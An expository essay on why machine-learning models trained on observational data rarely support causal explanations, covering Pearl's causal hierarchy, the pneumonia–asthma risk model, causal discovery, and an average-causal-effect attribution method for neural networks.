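# Causal explanations in machine learning, and why most learned models lack the causal structure to produce them

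## What a causal explanation is and what it can explain

A causal explanation of an event states what made the event happen and what would have changed it. People want such explanations from machine learning programs, which developers build by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules. A doctor wants to know why a program rates a patient as high-risk, and a rejected loan applicant wants to know what would have got the loan approved. Most available explanations instead report which things tend to occur together or describe the program's own arithmetic, because the programs learn from records of what happened, and such records do not by themselves show what causes what. The exceptions add something to these records, usually an experiment or an assumption about causes that someone is prepared to defend.

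A trained model is a function that takes in numbers describing a case (the features, such as a patient's age and temperature) and returns another number, the output, which is often a probability. To train it, developers collect past cases whose outcomes they know, run them through the function, and adjust its internal settings until the outputs come close to the outcomes. The records are usually observational data, meaning that nobody intervened to produce them. Training can use any association between a feature and an outcome, whatever the reason for it.

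### A fever, a disease and a predictor

Suppose 10% of people have a certain disease, and fever occurs in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Among 1,000 people, 100 are sick, and 80 of them have a fever. The other 900 are healthy, and 90 of them have a fever. So 170 people have a fever, and 80 of them, about 47%, are sick. Of the 830 without a fever, 20 are sick, about 2.4%. A model with fever as its only feature, trained on enough records like these, will return a 47% probability of disease for patients with a fever and 2.4% for those without. These probabilities are correct, and no model could make better predictions from fever alone.

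If a feverish patient takes a drug that lowers their temperature and does nothing else, the model's output for that patient drops from 47% to 2.4%, even though the patient is just as likely to be sick as before.

Describing precisely what went wrong requires a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each. The equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. The formal definition in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) also includes the probabilities of the background factors. The fever case needs two equations. A person is sick if background factor A is present, as it is in 10% of people. Background factor B represents resistance to fever and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A sick person has a fever if B is below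 0.8, and a healthy person has one if B is below 0.1.

These equations run in one direction, unlike those in school algebra. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, treat each equation as a separate mechanism that an outside action can change without changing the others. This is why the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, and not the reverse, even though one can calculate either length from the other.

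A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes, but no numbers. Here, a single arrow runs from disease to fever. If the disease also causes coughing, a second arrow runs from disease to cough. Fever and cough will then occur together more often than by chance, though neither causes the other. Disease is their confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together.

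An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. Giving everyone the drug amounts to do(fever = 0), which replaces the fever equation with fever = 0 and leaves the disease equation unchanged. A randomized experiment is the standard real-world case, since a coin toss decides who gets the treatment instead of the factors that normally would.

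### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives examples of each. Association covers what we can learn about a disease from a symptom, intervention covers whether an aspirin will cure a headache, and counterfactuals cover whether the aspirin stopped the headache. A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same instance if some variable had been different. The fever case gives a different number at each level, even though all three questions are about disease in the absence of fever.

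| Level | Question | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | Someone turns up without a fever. Is this person sick? | 2.4% |
| Intervention (doing) | A drug suppresses fever in everybody. Is a person picked at random sick? | 10% |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | This patient has a fever. Would the patient be sick if a drug had suppressed it? | 47% |

The model can return only the first of these for a person without a fever. If all thousand people take the drug, the model's outputs add up to about 24 sick people, although 100 are still sick.

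Pearl's central claim about the levels is that no amount of information from a lower level alone can answer questions at a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a version of this: for almost every structural causal model, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. Answering those questions requires assumptions, such as a causal graph. When data and assumptions together fix an answer uniquely, the answer is identifiable. In the fever case, the needed assumption was the graph's lack of an arrow from fever to disease. Pearl also wrote in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before. The ordering of the levels does not depend on that claim.

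Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. One counterfactual question is whether a patient who has a disease and a fever would have had the fever without the disease.

1. Infer the background factors from what happened. She is sick and has a fever, so her B lies somewhere below 0.8.
2. Change the variable. Set disease to 0 and leave her B alone.
3. Recompute. A healthy person has a fever only if B is below 0.1, and the chance of that, given that B is below 0.8, is 0.1 divided by 0.8, or 12.5%.

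So there is an 87.5% chance that without the disease she would have had no fever. This answer depends much more on the equations than the earlier ones did. Suppose that one chance factor decided whether a person runs a fever when sick, and a second, unrelated factor decided it when healthy. The frequencies in the records and the results of any experiment that gave people the disease or prevented it would stay the same. But the chance that she would have had a fever anyway would fall from 12.5% to 10%, because her fever while sick would no longer be evidence about whether she would have one when healthy.

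Experiments do not determine what would have happened in a particular case had someone acted differently. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, illustrates this with a game in which a player wins a dollar for guessing a coin toss correctly and loses a dollar for guessing wrong. Guessing heads and guessing tails each win half the time, so an experiment would show no difference between them. But a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost.

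### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The fever case involves two systems that are easy to confuse. Disease causes fever in the patient's body, and fever causes the output in the computer, so the combined graph is disease → fever → output. "The model returned 47% because the patient has a fever" is therefore a true causal explanation, and anyone can test it by changing the fever entry and running the model again. But it doesn't explain why the patient might be sick, because the fever is an effect of the disease.

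An explanation of the model describes what in the input or the computation made the model give its output, and it is faithful if it matches what really influenced that output. An explanation of the world describes what causes the real outcome that the model predicts. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a medical model can mislead readers who take it as an explanation of what causes patients' outcomes.

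This trap is well known in research on recourse, the advice people get on how to reverse an automated decision. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) notes that variables that do not cause the target can still cause the prediction. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) give the example of a hospital that screens visitors for Covid using a model whose features include symptoms. An explanation that looks for the easiest way to change the output may recommend cough drops, which get the visitor admitted but leave them just as infectious. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) finds that existing methods still typically optimize for a changed prediction without considering whether the person is any better off.

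An attribution, a number giving how much one input contributed to a model's output, can also understate a feature's causal effect. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, compared a standard attribution method with true intervention effects in small simulated systems. A feature that the outcome causes, as disease causes fever, scored high although changing it would leave the outcome unchanged. They also simulated a chain in which one feature affects the outcome entirely through a second. The model had both and relied on the second, so the first scored low even though changing it would have had a large effect. Similarly, if a vaccine protects through antibodies and a model is given the antibody count, the vaccination record adds almost nothing to the prediction, even though vaccination protects people.

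Many attribution methods involve a kind of intervention. They switch a feature from its current value to a baseline, such as "no fever", and record how much the model's output changes. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this measured effect as an association between the feature and the outcome, and works out the further conditions under which it shows that the feature is a direct cause. Unrecorded features are one of the things that can make that inference invalid. Some developers acknowledge this limit. *Hyper Hawkes Processes* (2025), which presents a model that forecasts the timing and type of future events, provides tools for inspecting part of the computation but warns that they describe the model's solution strategy, not causal relationships among the events.

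Whether an explanation should describe the model or the world depends on what it is for. Someone contesting a decision needs to know what the model actually based it on, even if the basis is a bad one, as König and colleagues point out. Someone trying to recover from an illness needs to know what causes recovery in the world. Karimi (2026) draws the same distinction in *Position*, where "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world's causal model, and a question about a network's internal weights is about the causal model of the network itself.

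Karimi also defends a much stronger thesis, that having the true causal model is both necessary and sufficient for answering every core question in explainable AI. The necessity claim is less impressive than it sounds, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model predicts. Karimi replies that the theorem sets an ideal, much as statisticians measure classifiers against the best possible one without ever having it. Karimi then makes a concession that is probably more useful in practice. Explanations based on correlation may be good enough for spotting patterns or biases, and causal grounding starts to matter when somebody intends to act.

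Readers can ask three questions about any explanation called "causal": what the intervention was on, where the causal graph came from, and what the explanation can be checked against. For the claim that fever drives the model's output, the intervention is on an input, the graph comes from the program itself, and anyone can check the claim by running the program again. For the claim that fever does not cause the disease, the graph comes from medical knowledge, and checking the claim requires a trial in which some patients get a fever-reducing drug and others do not.

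### What makes an explanation understandable

A causal claim can be correct and still explain little. The best-known account of why some explanations do more is James Woodward's. According to Woodward (1997), an explanation shows how the thing explained would change if the conditions cited for it changed, so it answers a range of "what if things had been different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the electric field around a long charged wire. The physical law that explains the field's strength also tells us what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. By the same test, a man's birth control pills do not explain why he hasn't become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant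 without them.

On this view, the reader needs to know how the inputs relate to the output, and a list of important inputs is a poor substitute. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) borrow an example in which someone takes a creature for a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If told that it has three wings, this person assumes it lost one. If told that it has two, they may decide it is a fly. To pass for a spider, it would need eight legs and no wings. No single number can express how much the judgement depends on wings, but a rule connecting legs and wings to the verdict can. Researchers often supply such a rule by fitting a simple model to the complicated one. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that this lets people answer what-if questions, but they object that the simple model holds only over a limited range of cases, and someone who does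 not know the range will trust it where it fails. A limited range is compatible with Woodward's account, since most useful causal relationships have one. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch only until it is stretched too far.

What counts as an explanation also depends on what the listener knows. Halpern and Pearl, who give a separate, exact definition of "cause", define an explanation as something the listener does not yet know for certain which, if true, would be a cause of the event. In their example, Mr. Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. His job is the explanation for someone who knows what asbestos does to lungs, while someone who already knows about the job needs to learn that asbestos fibres are linked to cancer, even though the causes are the same in both cases. Not every cause is an explanation by itself. If it took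 matches from two arsonists to burn down a forest, naming one of them leaves the listener asking who the other was.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain events and choose among causes. He complained that researchers in explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions instead of this work. One of the main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, called the foil, and they often leave the listener to guess the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. A foil also makes explaining easier. To explain why a program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it is enough to mention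 the eight legs and leave out the eyes and wings.

People also tend to pick one or two causes, with some bias, rather than ask for the full set. Pearl shows that there is a reason for part of this habit. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, yet people blame the match. Where there is no fire, striking a match would almost certainly start one, because oxygen is nearly always present, whereas supplying oxygen would almost never do so, because hardly anyone is striking a match.

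Miller's review also found that people are more satisfied by explanations that cite causes than by those that cite probabilities. A patient who is told that 47% of people with a fever have the disease can still reasonably ask why the fever and the disease go together. This preference doesn't prove that causal explanations help people understand a machine better, which has to be tested by experiment.

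Karimi reports, but does not share, the view that people do not seem to reason with variables and equations. On this view, people think about objects and forces, and about mass and friction. They ask what would have happened if an object had not been there, which is awkward to write as a change in a variable's value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related gap. A causal graph shows what affects what but leaves out where the parts are, how they fit together and how long each step takes, which an engineer or a biologist would expect in a description of a mechanism. Some why-questions are also requests for a narrative. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom "why" can mean "how come?", a request for an account of the process. Miller also cites others who hold that a plain question asked out of curiosity has no foil and should be answered with an unbroken chain of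 events.

One experiment in Miller's review supports both camps. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people two colliding balls and tracked their eyes while they judged what would have happened without the collision. Their gaze followed the path that one of the balls would have taken. They were working out a counterfactual, as in Pearl's account, but they did it by picturing an object moving through space. Karimi's suggested remedy is to build layers of more abstract variables on top of the causal model, closer to the terms people think in. Karimi says that work is unfinished, and critics doubt that it will be enough.

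## A pneumonia risk model, and why observational data alone do not reveal causes

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models would predict each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, and according to one rule, a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

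Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for people with pneumonia. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the project, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the scientific society AAAS, that the doctors decided the rule linking asthma to lower risk was probably a true pattern in the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

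Some invented numbers show how such a rule could kill people. Suppose pneumonia kills 30% of asthmatic patients who stay at home and 5% of those in intensive care. It kills 10% of other patients, all of whom stay at home. If every asthmatic goes to intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5% with asthma and 10% without. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that the next asthmatic patient is less likely to die than a patient without asthma, as long as both are treated as usual. But if the hospital uses this model to choose whom to send home, it will choose the asthmatics, and their death rate will rise from 5% to 30%. The 30% appears nowhere in the records, because no asthmatic stayed at home, so the records would be the same if the true figure were 3%.

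In this example, asthma does cause a lower risk of dying, because it gets patients into intensive care. That remains true as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatics as they do. But to decide whether to admit an asthmatic patient, a hospital needs to know the effect of a different intervention, sending the patient home.

### What a readable model did and did not provide

The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as retraining without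 asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because anyone could correct it by changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets in 2015. It describes 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 died, using 46 features such as age, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their preferred model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus contributions from a few pairs of features:

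log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

Log-odds are a rescaled probability. Each f is a curve or a small heat map that a doctor can look at. With ten pairs, this model had the highest AUC in the comparison, 0.857. Random forests, which average many decision trees, scored 0.846, and logistic regression had the lowest score, 0.843.

The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain are associated with a lower risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that early, aggressive care explains those patterns as well. A doctor who sees such a pattern in one of the model's curves can delete or redraw that curve.

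People could find the asthma rule because the model was readable, but they recognized it as dangerous because they already knew some medicine. The curve doesn't distinguish an effect of asthma on the lungs from an effect on hospital admissions. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves causally, since adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves of correlated features. For example, predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86, but the age curve alone doesn't show why. The first jump might come from people retiring and changing their insurance, and the second from doctors treating patients over 85 differently, or both might be accidents of the sample.

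Redrawing a curve does not reveal how asthma affects risk either. Setting asthma's contribution to zero is safer than leaving it negative, but the true contribution for an asthmatic patient at home is probably well above zero, and someone has to estimate it from other evidence. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unedited model is good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under current care, but needs repair before it guides treatment.

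### Identical data from different causes

More varied records often could not fill a gap like the missing death rate in the pneumonia example, even in a system with just two variables and unlimited data.

Suppose X and Y each take the value 0 or 1, and we have a million records of both. In half of the records both are 0, and in the other half both are 1. At least three systems could produce these records.

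| System | Equations | Records | Chance that Y = 1 under do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X = coin toss; Y = X | half (0, 0), half (1, 1) | 1 |
| Common cause | X = coin toss; Y = same coin toss | half (0, 0), half (1, 1) | 1/2 |
| Y causes X | Y = coin toss; X = Y | half (0, 0), half (1, 1) | 1/2 |

A model trained to predict Y from X will be 100% accurate on new records from all three systems, and its explanation, "Y is 1 because X is 1", will accurately describe its own computation. But if someone intervenes to set X to 1, Y will become 1 as a result only in the system where X causes Y. In the other two, Y will still depend on the coin.

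The records do limit the chance that Y = 1 under do(X = 1) to between 1/2 and 1. X is already 1 in half the cases, so setting it to 1 changes nothing there, and Y will still be 1 in at least that half. The systems in the table are at the two ends of this range, and more records of the same kind will never narrow it.

Experiments leave a similar gap at the next level, counterfactuals, as in Pearl's coin-guessing game. Let X and U be independent fair coins, with U unobserved. In one system, Y is 1 when exactly one of the coins shows 1, written Y = X xor U. In another, Y = U, so X has no effect on Y. In both systems, the four combinations of X and Y are equally common. Whether X is set to 0 or 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both systems, so no experiment on X can tell them apart.

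If we observe X = 1 and Y = 1 in a single case, the two systems imply different values for what Y would have been if X had been 0. Under Y = X xor U, the coin U must have shown 0, so Y would have been 0. Under Y = U, the coin must have shown 1, so Y would still have been 1. If X is a drug and Y is recovery, the xor drug cures half of all patients and prevents the other half from recovering, while the other drug does nothing. A patient who recovered after taking the xor drug recovered because of it, whereas a patient who recovered after taking the other drug would have recovered anyway. A randomized trial of any size could not distinguish the two drugs, because both would show a recovery rate of about 50% in every arm.

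### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, leaves little hope that realistic systems avoid the problem in these examples, even if the examples look contrived. A higher level of Pearl's hierarchy collapses to a lower one, for a given system, if every causal model that matches the system at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. If interventions collapsed to observations, for example, any model with the right observational probabilities would also predict every experiment correctly. They proved that the set of systems for which such a collapse happens has measure zero.

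"Measure zero" means that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of all possible systems, just as a line on a sheet of paper takes up no area. A point chosen at random on the sheet has zero probability of landing on the line, although the line exists. A lamp with a perfect switch is one such exception, because experiments completely determine the counterfactual. If they show that the lamp is always on when the switch is up and always off when it is down, then a lamp that is on now would certainly have been off with the switch down.

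If the switch works only 99% of the time in each position, the collapse disappears. The chance that a lit lamp would have been off with the switch down is then between about 99% and 100%, and experiments do not determine the exact value. This uncertainty hardly matters in practice, which points to two limits on what the theorem establishes. First, it does not give the size of the gap, which can be tiny, as with the lamp, or as wide as possible, as with the coins. Second, it shows that for almost every system some question at the higher level remains undetermined, but a particular question may still have a definite answer.

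The theorem also applies to large neural networks trained only on observational data, even though a big enough network can approximate practically any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose equations are all neural networks and whose background factors are random numbers between 0 and 1. The paper proves that for any structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three levels. It also proves that for almost every true system, another neural causal model matches all the observational data but gives different answers about interventions. Neural networks can therefore represent the truth, but observational training gives no reason to expect that they will. The theorem does not cover a network that also learns from interventions,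 whether its own or other people's.

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) quantify the resulting error for systems of yes-or-no variables. Suppose two models fit the data perfectly but disagree about 40% of the possible interventions. Whatever a learner predicts, it will be wrong about at least 20% of all possible interventions if the true model is the one that matches its predictions less well. More data of the same kind will not reduce this minimum if the two models differ only in situations that never arise without intervention.

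They also produced the problem in practice, using images of three handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. Standard image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, which broke the link between hue and size. The networks' outputs disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes on 26% of the edits, just as often as labels based on hue would have.

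### Narrowing down the candidates

With three or more variables, observational data can at least rule out some causal graphs. In the earlier example of a disease that causes both fever and cough, the two symptoms are correlated in the population as a whole, but uncorrelated among the sick and among the healthy. A chain in which fever causes the disease and the disease causes the cough would produce the same pattern, and so would the reverse chain. These three graphs belong to one Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same pattern of related and unrelated variables.

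Two separate causes of one effect leave a different pattern. Suppose flu and sunstroke both cause fever but are unrelated in the whole population. Among people with a fever, those without sunstroke are more likely to have flu, because something must have caused the fever. An algorithm that finds this pattern can infer that both arrows point to fever. Karimi, in the appendix of the paper that treats explainable AI as a causal problem, lists this structure among those that make the two outer variables vary together. That is right only if the records were selected by the shared effect, as when a clinic records only feverish patients.

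Causal discovery algorithms search for graphs that fit such patterns. As Karimi notes, they usually rely on two assumptions that researchers cannot fully check with the data. One, called causal sufficiency, is that no hidden variable causes two of the recorded ones. In the coin table, this would rule out the common-cause system but still leave the direction of the arrow open. The other, called faithfulness, is that variables are unrelated only because of the graph's structure, not because two effects happen to cancel. This is a different sense of the word from the faithfulness of an explanation. The assumption would have failed in the pneumonia case if intensive care had exactly offset the danger of asthma. Asthma and death would then have been unrelated in the records, and an algorithm that assumes faithfulness would have left out the arrow between them.

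Some methods add assumptions about the form of the equations. If an effect equals some function of its cause plus random noise independent of that cause, then usually no equation of the same form fits in the reverse direction, so researchers can infer the direction of causation from the data. This works only if the assumed form is right. Searching for the right graph is also hard, because three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops and ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸.

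A causal graph justified on other grounds can sometimes answer questions that experiments cannot. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, describe a casino with three slot machines that pay out with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 20%. A data scientist suspects that the casino reads each customer's mood, predicts which machine the customer will choose, and gives that machine the 40% payout. Customers then win 40% of the time. They would also win 40% of the time if assigned to machines at random, since (60 + 40 + 20)/3 = 40. Yet if the data scientist is right, a customer who chose machine 2 would have had a 60% chance of winning on machine 0. If the casino ignores moods, so that nothing influences both the choice and the payout, that chance would have been 40%. Neither observation nor randomization can resolve this disagreement,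 but knowing the correct graph does. It would not resolve the xor example, because both of those systems are compatible with a graph that has an arrow from X to Y.

Intervening is the most direct way to eliminate candidates. In the coin table, setting X to 1 ten times and getting Y = 1 each time would leave X → Y as the only plausible system, since the others would produce that result with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Khanzadeh and colleagues automate this strategy. Their procedure picks an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, performs it, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no allowed intervention can distinguish those that remain. On the digit images, they needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to establish what a network was responding to.

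Their guarantee holds only if the initial candidates include the correct one. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, and for these the procedure could issue a false certificate without warning. Twenty more random interventions showed that 69% of these certificates were false.

Researchers can't alter a patient as easily as they can edit an image. Caruana points out that collecting the right data on asthma would be unethical because it would mean withholding care from people who need it.

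### Why accurate predictors use effects and proxies

Several causal structures can fit the same data, and training does not favour causes when a model only has to predict well on similar cases, because causes have no predictive advantage there. Fever, for example, is an effect of disease and predicts it well. The asthma feature predicted survival partly because it was a proxy for intensive care, which was not among the 46 features.

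The features an ideal predictor needs, called the Markov boundary, include more than the target's causes. The boundary consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. If the target is a disease that causes fever, for example, the boundary includes both the fever and yesterday's vaccination, which could also have caused it. The vaccination does not affect the disease, but knowing about it lowers the probability that someone with a fever has the disease, because it offers another explanation for the fever. Under standard assumptions, once we know the features in the boundary, all other features add no information about the target.

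Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, measured how much predictions improve when a method is given only the features in the Markov boundary. They generated 3,450 prediction tasks, each with 1,000 cases and between 40 and 1,000 features, from simulated causal models, so the true boundary was known. They ran six prediction methods on these tasks. With only the features in the true boundary, the typical prediction error fell by 35% for ridge regression, a linear method that uses every feature it is given. It fell by 12% for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, and by 4% for XGBoost, which selects features as it builds decision trees.

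A simple linear model shows where the gain comes from. With n cases, p features that include the whole boundary, and noise of variance σ², estimating the weights adds an expected error of

σ² × p / (n − p − 1).

For 1,000 cases and 200 features, that is about 25% of the noise variance. With a boundary of 20 features, it is about 2%. Leaving out a feature that belongs in the boundary reduces accuracy no matter how many cases there are, because the model lacks the information that feature carries.

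In practice the boundary is unknown, so Wan and colleagues tried to recover it with causal discovery algorithms. One well-known algorithm finished only 9% of the tasks with 80 features within the computing limit, and none with 100. The most reliable one, Grow-Shrink, could handle 200 features. Ridge regression did better with the features Grow-Shrink selected than with the full table in 99% of those tasks, but TabPFN did so in only 37%. The algorithms tended to drop features that mattered, which hurts accuracy more than keeping irrelevant ones. A developer who wants accuracy from a modern method will therefore often do best to give it all the features. Even a perfectly recovered boundary would be misleading as a list of causes.

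Models that predict from causes might still do better when circumstances change, because a causal mechanism is supposed to stay the same from place to place while other associations vary. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this idea in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 tasks with real data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task they trained models on some groups, places or periods and tested them on others. They used published research and expert advice to sort the features by their causal relation to the outcome. In the diabetes task, for example, they classed education and past smoking as causal and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity and diet as "arguably causal", because diabetes also changes how people eat and what they weigh.

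Models that used all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new groups. In seven tasks, models that used only the clearly causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone. In each of the five tasks that included known effects of the target, adding these effects to the causal features improved accuracy on new groups.

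One reason for this result is that the causal lists were short. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt classed only 5 of 7,491 features as clearly causal, so the comparison partly reflects how much information each model had. Models using their broader lists of arguably causal features performed much closer to those using the full set. They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none beat the full set. The exceptions all came from a task about whether students answer questions correctly, and they all left out the skill being tested, which is surely a cause.

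Algorithms designed to find or exploit causes did no better. The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, returned causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. In the unemployment task, it classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, though Nastl and Hardt consider this a result of unemployment.

These results do not refute the mathematical case for causal features, but that case is more limited than people often assume. A predictor based on all the direct causes is guaranteed to have the smallest worst-case error when the other variables may change by any amount. Under mild changes, other predictors can do much better. The guarantee also requires that the data include every direct cause and that each cause work the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt doubt both conditions, noting that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in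 California.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the advantage of using all features to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between places. Features that are not causes can then improve predictions because they carry information about the confounder. However, using all features is not always best. In *When Shifts Happen*, the slides for this work, a neural network reached 73.8% accuracy on new groups with arguably causal features, 73.3% with all features, and 69.7% with clearly causal features alone.

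Nastl and Hardt themselves name pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task where causal methods may do better. It differs from most of their tasks because a model used to decide who is admitted changes the care patients get, and that care made asthma look safe.

### Does explanation require the true causal model?

If data alone do not determine the causal model, it matters how much of that model an explanation needs. Karimi argues that it needs the whole true model, based on two theorems about six questions. Two of the questions are about data (what explains its distribution, and what factors generate it), two are about a trained model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal parts work), and two are about a decision (why it came out as it did, and why it would have differed for another input).

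The sufficiency theorem holds that anyone with the true model can answer all six questions if the causal graph has no loops and there are no unmeasured confounders. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a structural causal model with known probabilities determines every observational, interventional and counterfactual probability. But the model has to include the system the questions are about. A complete causal model of pneumonia would not show how a hospital's software computes a risk score unless it included the software's equations.

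According to the necessity theorem, a model that differs from the true one in any equation, or in the probabilities of its background factors, must get at least one of the six questions wrong. The proof depends on the assumption that at least one of the six questions has different answers under any two different models being considered. A wrong model differs from the true one, so some question has a different answer under it, and that answer is inaccurate because Karimi defines accuracy relative to the true model.

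The argument therefore depends on the assumption, which does not hold for structural causal models in general. For example, let U be a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and compare the models Y = U and Y = 1 − U. Their equations differ only in which side of the coin we call 1, so the models agree on all data, interventions and counterfactuals about Y. The first result of Xia and colleagues gives many more examples, since it provides a neural causal model that matches the true system at all three levels, usually with quite different equations.

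Karimi could reply that the question about what factors generate the data is about the background factors themselves. The question would then separate the two coin models, but only because it is about part of the model, so answering it naturally requires that part. Karimi instead defends the assumption by pointing out that two models with the same observational data but a differently directed arrow will predict different results for an intervention on that arrow. This is a good argument about models with different graphs, but it does not cover models that share a graph and differ in their equations.

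We can still make the weaker claim that answering every question at all three levels correctly requires a model that agrees with the true one on every answer. But few people need to answer every question. A health service deciding whether to buy a drug needs to know its average effect, which a randomized trial can provide even if nobody knows how the drug works. The trial cannot distinguish Y = X xor U from Y = U, but the difference matters only for questions about what would have happened to a particular patient. In the fever example, it was enough to know that no arrow runs from fever to disease.

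Karimi concedes that this approach replaces one hard problem with another. The argument for it is that researchers would at least have a standard for judging explanations, instead of inventing more methods without one. That standard is much easier to reach for questions about a trained model's own behaviour than for questions about pneumonia.

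## How Chattopadhyay et al. (2019) measure the causal effect of a network's inputs

Anyone with access to a trained model can find out what it responds to by changing an input and running it again. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) used this fact in *Neural Network Attributions* to build a method of explanation, which estimates how much a neural network's output would change, on average, if someone set one input to a chosen value. They described it as, to the best of their knowledge, the first attribution method to start from the principles of causality. Its central quantity is older, but the method is a good example of what a causal explanation of a model involves.

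### The network as a causal model

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron in the input layer holds one feature, and every later neuron computes its value from the layer before it. The network therefore has the form of a structural causal model, with a variable for each neuron and an equation for each variable. The causal graph has an arrow from each neuron to the neurons it feeds. The developers designed this graph, so nobody has to infer it from data.

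The next step is to remove the hidden neurons between the inputs and the output. Take a network with inputs a and b, one hidden neuron h = 2a + b, and the output y = h². Substituting for h gives y = (2a + b)², which leaves a graph with only two arrows, from a to y and from b to y. The same substitution works in principle for a network with millions of neurons, but nobody writes out the resulting formula, since running the network computes its value.

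The inputs come from outside the network and have no equations in it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that inputs can share background causes, which make them vary together, but that no input causes another. In their example of an image, neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, but painting over one part leaves the pixels next to it unchanged. Under this assumption, setting one input from outside leaves the others distributed as they were in the data.

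### The average causal effect

The average causal effect of setting the input xᵢ to a value α is

ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline.

The first term is the mean output when xᵢ equals α in every case and the other inputs vary as usual. The baseline is the average of that term over all possible values of α, from lowest to highest, weighted equally. A positive result means this value of xᵢ raises the output more than a typical value would. Someone who knows which interventions are likely can weight the values accordingly, or use one meaningful reference value as the baseline.

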